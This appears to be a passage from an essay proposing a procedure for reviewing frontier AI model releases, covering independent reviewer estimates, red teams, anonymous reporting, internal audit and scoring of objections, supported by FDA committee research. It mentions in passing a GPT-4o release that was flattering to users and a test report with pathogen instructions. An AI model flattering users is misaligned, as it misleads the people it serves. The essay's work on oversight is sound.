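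The best evidence for this step comes from the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs and medical devices. Until 2007, their members voted one after another and explained their votes as they went. They then switched to voting simultaneously. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by Chan and Markou, compares transcripts of 563 meetings from before and after the change. The share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 26%. Members also discussed a wider range of topics, shared the speaking time more equally and asked each other a larger share of their questions. Chan and Markou attribute about half of the fall in unanimity to these richer discussions. When members have to vote without hearing their colleagues' votes first, they have more reason to find out beforehand what their colleagues know.

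The committees' advice seems to have improved too. Under the old system, 6 of the 70 drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved were later withdrawn for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, from Emory's Goizueta Business School, quotes Chan calling simultaneous decisions "more than twice as effective", which is too strong for a comparison based on 11 withdrawals. Later safety warnings are better evidence because they are more common. Of the drugs that went on sale without the FDA's most serious warning, 33% of those reviewed under the old system later received it, compared with 9% under the new one. The committees recommended slightly more drugs than before, so they hadn't simply become more cautious.

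All the committees changed at about the same time, so Chan and Markou had no comparison group. Other reforms of the period, such as tighter rules on conflicts of interest, may explain part of the improvement. The committee members were outside experts with no boss present. Chan and Markou think disagreement may be riskier for permanent colleagues, in which case the same change could help those colleagues more.

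Private judgments also prevent copying, though copying may be the smaller problem. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimate that about half of the FDA's panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. But they did so in only 9% of the votes they cast in sequence. Temporary members were more prone to this than regular ones, so a developer should take particular care with reviewers who are new to the group.

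The chair should not share the reviewers' estimates until they have discussed the evidence. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) reports four experiments using hidden profiles, tasks whose right answer emerges only when members pool their information. People who learned the others' preferences at the start were less likely to find that answer, even when one of the others favoured it, because they paid less attention to the facts that came out afterwards. Chan and Markou advise groups to "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments".

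Reviewers should still sign their pages. The FDA advises its committees against secret ballots so that readers know which expert holds which opinion. A security specialist's doubt about access controls, for example, deserves more weight than a policy analyst's.

When the chair circulates the facts, she also lists who knows about what. Sunstein and Hastie (2015) recommend this too in *How to defeat groupthink*, relying on what is probably the same 1995 experiment that Collins cites. The list can also reveal gaps in testing. If nobody is listed for industrial control systems, the company has probably not tested whether its model can attack them.

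### Doubters, juniors and the executive

The chair then picks the two or three most worried reviewers as the decision red team. Sunstein and Hastie recommend red teams especially when the members sincerely want to find mistakes and have clear incentives to do so, which fits Nemeth's findings on genuine dissent. For the same reason, the red team should present its paper as its members' own opinion, not as devil's advocacy. The members need several days free of other work, access to raw test results, and the right to question whoever produced them.

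If most reviewers want to delay, the chair should pick the least worried ones instead, because a group can also overstate a danger. If all twelve agree, she shouldn't ask anyone to pretend to disagree. An outside assessor would be more useful, since twelve reviewers with no concerns may all have missed the same problem.

At the meeting, junior reviewers speak first. In the US Supreme Court, the Chief Justice now speaks and votes first and the most junior justice last, according to U.S. Courts' *Supreme Court Procedures*. Sunstein has cited the court as a body that votes in reverse order of seniority, possibly because some older accounts describe that custom.

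Some evidence suggests that speaking order matters. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* covers meetings of an FDA panel on heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. The reason isn't clear from this result. If early speakers shape the majority's view, going first gives junior reviewers influence they would otherwise lack. Going first also exposes them, but a reviewer who has already written down her doubt only has to repeat it.

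The executive who will make the decision speaks last. Sunstein and Hastie mention reports that recent chairs of the Federal Reserve polled their advisers before revealing their own preferences. Speaking last works only if the reviewers can't guess what the executive prefers. An executive who has promised customers a launch date has already revealed her preference, so the date should stay provisional until the review ends.

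### An anonymous route

Some people with important facts won't be among the twelve, and others will be afraid to sign a page. An anonymous route lets them report what they know, but it is a weak tool because executives may discount a warning from an unknown source, and in a team of five the fact itself may identify the sender.

Whoever runs the route should be able to exchange messages with the sender, because when a chatbot passed on juniors' objections, the juniors suffered from not being able to defend them. Whoever runs it should also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the sender. For example, after a tip that someone had logged a successful attack as inconclusive, they could recheck every inconclusive run, which might confirm the tip without pointing to anyone.

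### Replies, the board and internal audit

An objection is material if it describes a specific way the release could cause serious harm and points to a fact or a missing test. "This feels too risky" doesn't qualify, but the chair should help the reviewer work out what prompted the feeling. Such help might have been useful to the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off.

Someone other than the author of the disputed work then writes a reply. She can accept the objection and name a fix, order a test, or reject the objection with reasons, as the NRC must when it decides a differing professional opinion. A promised reply also gives people more reason to speak, because they know somebody will have to consider what they say.

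If the objector still disagrees, her objection goes to the board in her own words, with the reply, before the release. The directors don't have to agree with her. The aim is to make sure objections reach the most senior decision-makers, which didn't happen before Challenger's last flight.

Directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they oversee. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes internal audit, which is already standard in banking. An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk management works and reports to the board instead of to senior management. The head of audit tells the board how far to trust executives' estimates of how large a risk is. When Schuett wrote, none of the frontier developers seemed to have such a team.

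Schuett suggests that auditors could sit in on discussions of test results and challenge biased readings. They could also interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company follows its safety framework in practice or only on paper. He thinks they could receive whistleblowers' concerns too. That would make them a sensible choice to run the anonymous route, because they don't answer to the managers involved and sensitive information stays inside the company.

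Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of a model, of the systems around it, and of governance, which includes release decisions and the power to override them. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, since auditors need little specialist knowledge of AI and the rules change slowly. But they found little evidence that outside checks on developers covered governance. Under this procedure, an auditor would check that reviewers wrote their pages before talking to each other, that failed tests appear in the final report, and that the board saw each unresolved objection unedited.

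Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a team of outside specialists led by an employee. Such a team could help with the shortage of expertise, but managers could still pressure its leader.

### Scoring objections

Six and twelve months after the release, the company compares the objections, including those it rejected, with what happened. Serious harm will be rare, so reviewers should also make smaller predictions that can be checked, such as whether outsiders will defeat a particular safeguard within a month.

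The scores will be lopsided because nobody learns whether a cancelled release would have gone well, just as Chan and Markou couldn't follow drugs that never reached the market. Scores also shouldn't determine each reviewer's pay, because reviewers might then object only when they were certain. A bonus for the whole group's accuracy would be safer, judging by the urn experiments.

### Twelve reviewers and one flaw

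An invented example shows what more candour could achieve. Twelve reviewers examine a release with a serious flaw, and each independently has a 30% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 98.6%

If a reviewer who notices the flaw speaks up only 20% of the time, each reviewer has a 6% chance of both noticing and speaking. The chance that anybody voices the concern is then

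1 − 0.94¹² ≈ 52%

If reviewers who notice a problem speak up 70% of the time, the figure rises to 94%. If that rate stayed at 20%, a company would need 46 reviewers to reach 94%.

But people also object by mistake. Suppose each reviewer has a 10% chance of raising a mistaken objection to any release, sound or flawed. At least one of the twelve will then object to 72% of sound releases. When those who notice a flaw speak 70% of the time, 98% of flawed releases draw an objection of some kind, right or wrong. If 5% of releases are flawed, the chance of a flaw after someone has objected is

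(0.05 × 0.983) / (0.05 × 0.983 + 0.95 × 0.718) ≈ 6.7%

The objection has barely changed the odds. A company that stopped every release that drew an objection would stop nearly three quarters of its sound releases.

Counting objections helps a little. When there are three or more, the chance that the release is flawed rises to about 25%, but a company that waited for three objections before acting would miss 28% of flawed releases. The count is also much weaker evidence if reviewers copy each other.

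Investigating what each objector says is far more useful. If an investigator confirms 90% of the correct objections and wrongly confirms 5% of the mistaken ones, a release with at least one confirmed objection has a 45% chance of being flawed. About 92% of flawed releases would have a confirmed objection, compared with 6% of sound ones. The procedure therefore requires a reply to the content of each objection and doesn't let anyone block a release merely by objecting.

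All of these figures depend on the reviewers noticing flaws independently. If they share a blind spot, perhaps because they all rely on the same tests, candour helps much less. In each row below, a reviewer still has a 30% chance on average of noticing a flaw.

| How reviewers notice flaws | Someone notices | Someone speaks, at 20% candour | Someone speaks, at 70% candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 98.6% | 52% | 94% |
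| Half of all flaws are invisible to everyone | 50% | 39% | 50% |
| All twelve notice or none does | 30% | 28% | 30% |

In the last row, encouraging people to speak adds two percentage points, and a hundred more reviewers of the same kind would add almost nothing. Adding one outsider who uses different tests and has her own 30% chance of noticing would raise the chance that someone notices from 30% to 51%. A developer should therefore find out how much its reviewers' evidence overlaps before deciding whether to spend money on encouraging candour or on new tests.

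### Delay, secrecy and other costs

In the invented example, twenty releases would produce about 24 mistaken objections and two or three correct ones. If an investigator needs two days for each objection, the work comes to under three days per release. The delay to the release is a larger burden. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, so a two-week review would take up roughly an eighth of the time between releases, though some of it could overlap with testing.

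Schuett accepts that auditors might have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months, after OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a demonstration. But those mistakes were embarrassing rather than dangerous, and a developer with a rival close behind may not agree that a delay would benefit it. A shorter version of the procedure, with only private pages and written replies, would be enough for many updates. The developer should choose between the versions based on what changed in the model's training rather than how routine the update seems, because the flattering GPT-4o also seemed routine.

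The procedure also lets more people see sensitive material, which makes leaks more likely. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a test report might contain instructions for a weapon. Gomez and colleagues discuss different levels of access for different auditors, controlled rooms for reading sensitive material, and access that expires. Most reviewers can be told that the model gave instructions for making a pathogen without reading the instructions themselves. But a manager could use secrecy as an excuse to hide a bad result, so the chair should log every refusal of access and send the log to internal audit.

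Some reviewers may engage in *strategic dissent*, which means objecting for personal advantage, for instance so that nobody can blame them later. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* describes how one vote rarely decides the outcome in a large committee, so members who gain personally from voting a certain way may do so regardless of the evidence. This is a reason to have twelve reviewers rather than fifty. Other reviewers object out of habit. If someone objects to every release, the fact that she objected carries no information, but she may still have found a failed test. The company should respond to the facts she raises and use her past scores to decide how much weight to give her judgment. It shouldn't remove her just for being tiresome, since her objection may encourage a quieter colleague to speak.

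A review can also end up being done for show. Reviewers might copy last month's page, and managers might answer every objection by saying how seriously they take safety. Schuett notes a similar worry that an organisation may care more about being seen to have an external audit than about what the auditors find. A review done for show could be worse than no review, because directors would put more trust in decisions that were just as poor.

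The procedure helps least when executives already understand the danger and decide to go ahead. Directors will still hear the objection before the release, and they can stop it if they have the power and are willing to use it. If they agree with the executives, the release goes ahead and the objector gains only a dated record of what she said and why they rejected it.

### What a board could look for

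The number of objections won't tell directors whether the procedure works, as Harrison warned about the NRC's. They could learn more from these signs:

| What to check | Encouraging sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| First private estimates | They differ, and the discussion changes some of them | They are nearly identical for every release |
| Objections that proved correct | Some did, and many did not | Almost all did, or none did |
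| What objections changed | Tests, safeguards or dates, sometimes because of junior staff | Only the wording of reports |
| Raw test records | Important failures also appear in the final report | Failures disappear on the way |
| Anonymous reports | Some senders later agree to give their names | Serious facts arrive only anonymously |
| Objectors' careers | Pay and promotion like those of their peers | Worse reviews or more departures |

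If nearly all objectors turn out to be right, as in the second row, staff are probably waiting until they are certain and keeping quiet about weaker evidence that somebody should have checked, even though the company might be proud of that record. In the invented example, where people are fairly candid, only about one objection in ten is correct.

The board can also test the procedure directly. Internal audit could run a practice review of an imaginary model and give one junior tester evidence of a serious flaw. If the directors receive a softened version of the evidence, or never hear of it, the auditors can compare the documents from each handover to find where it was softened or lost.
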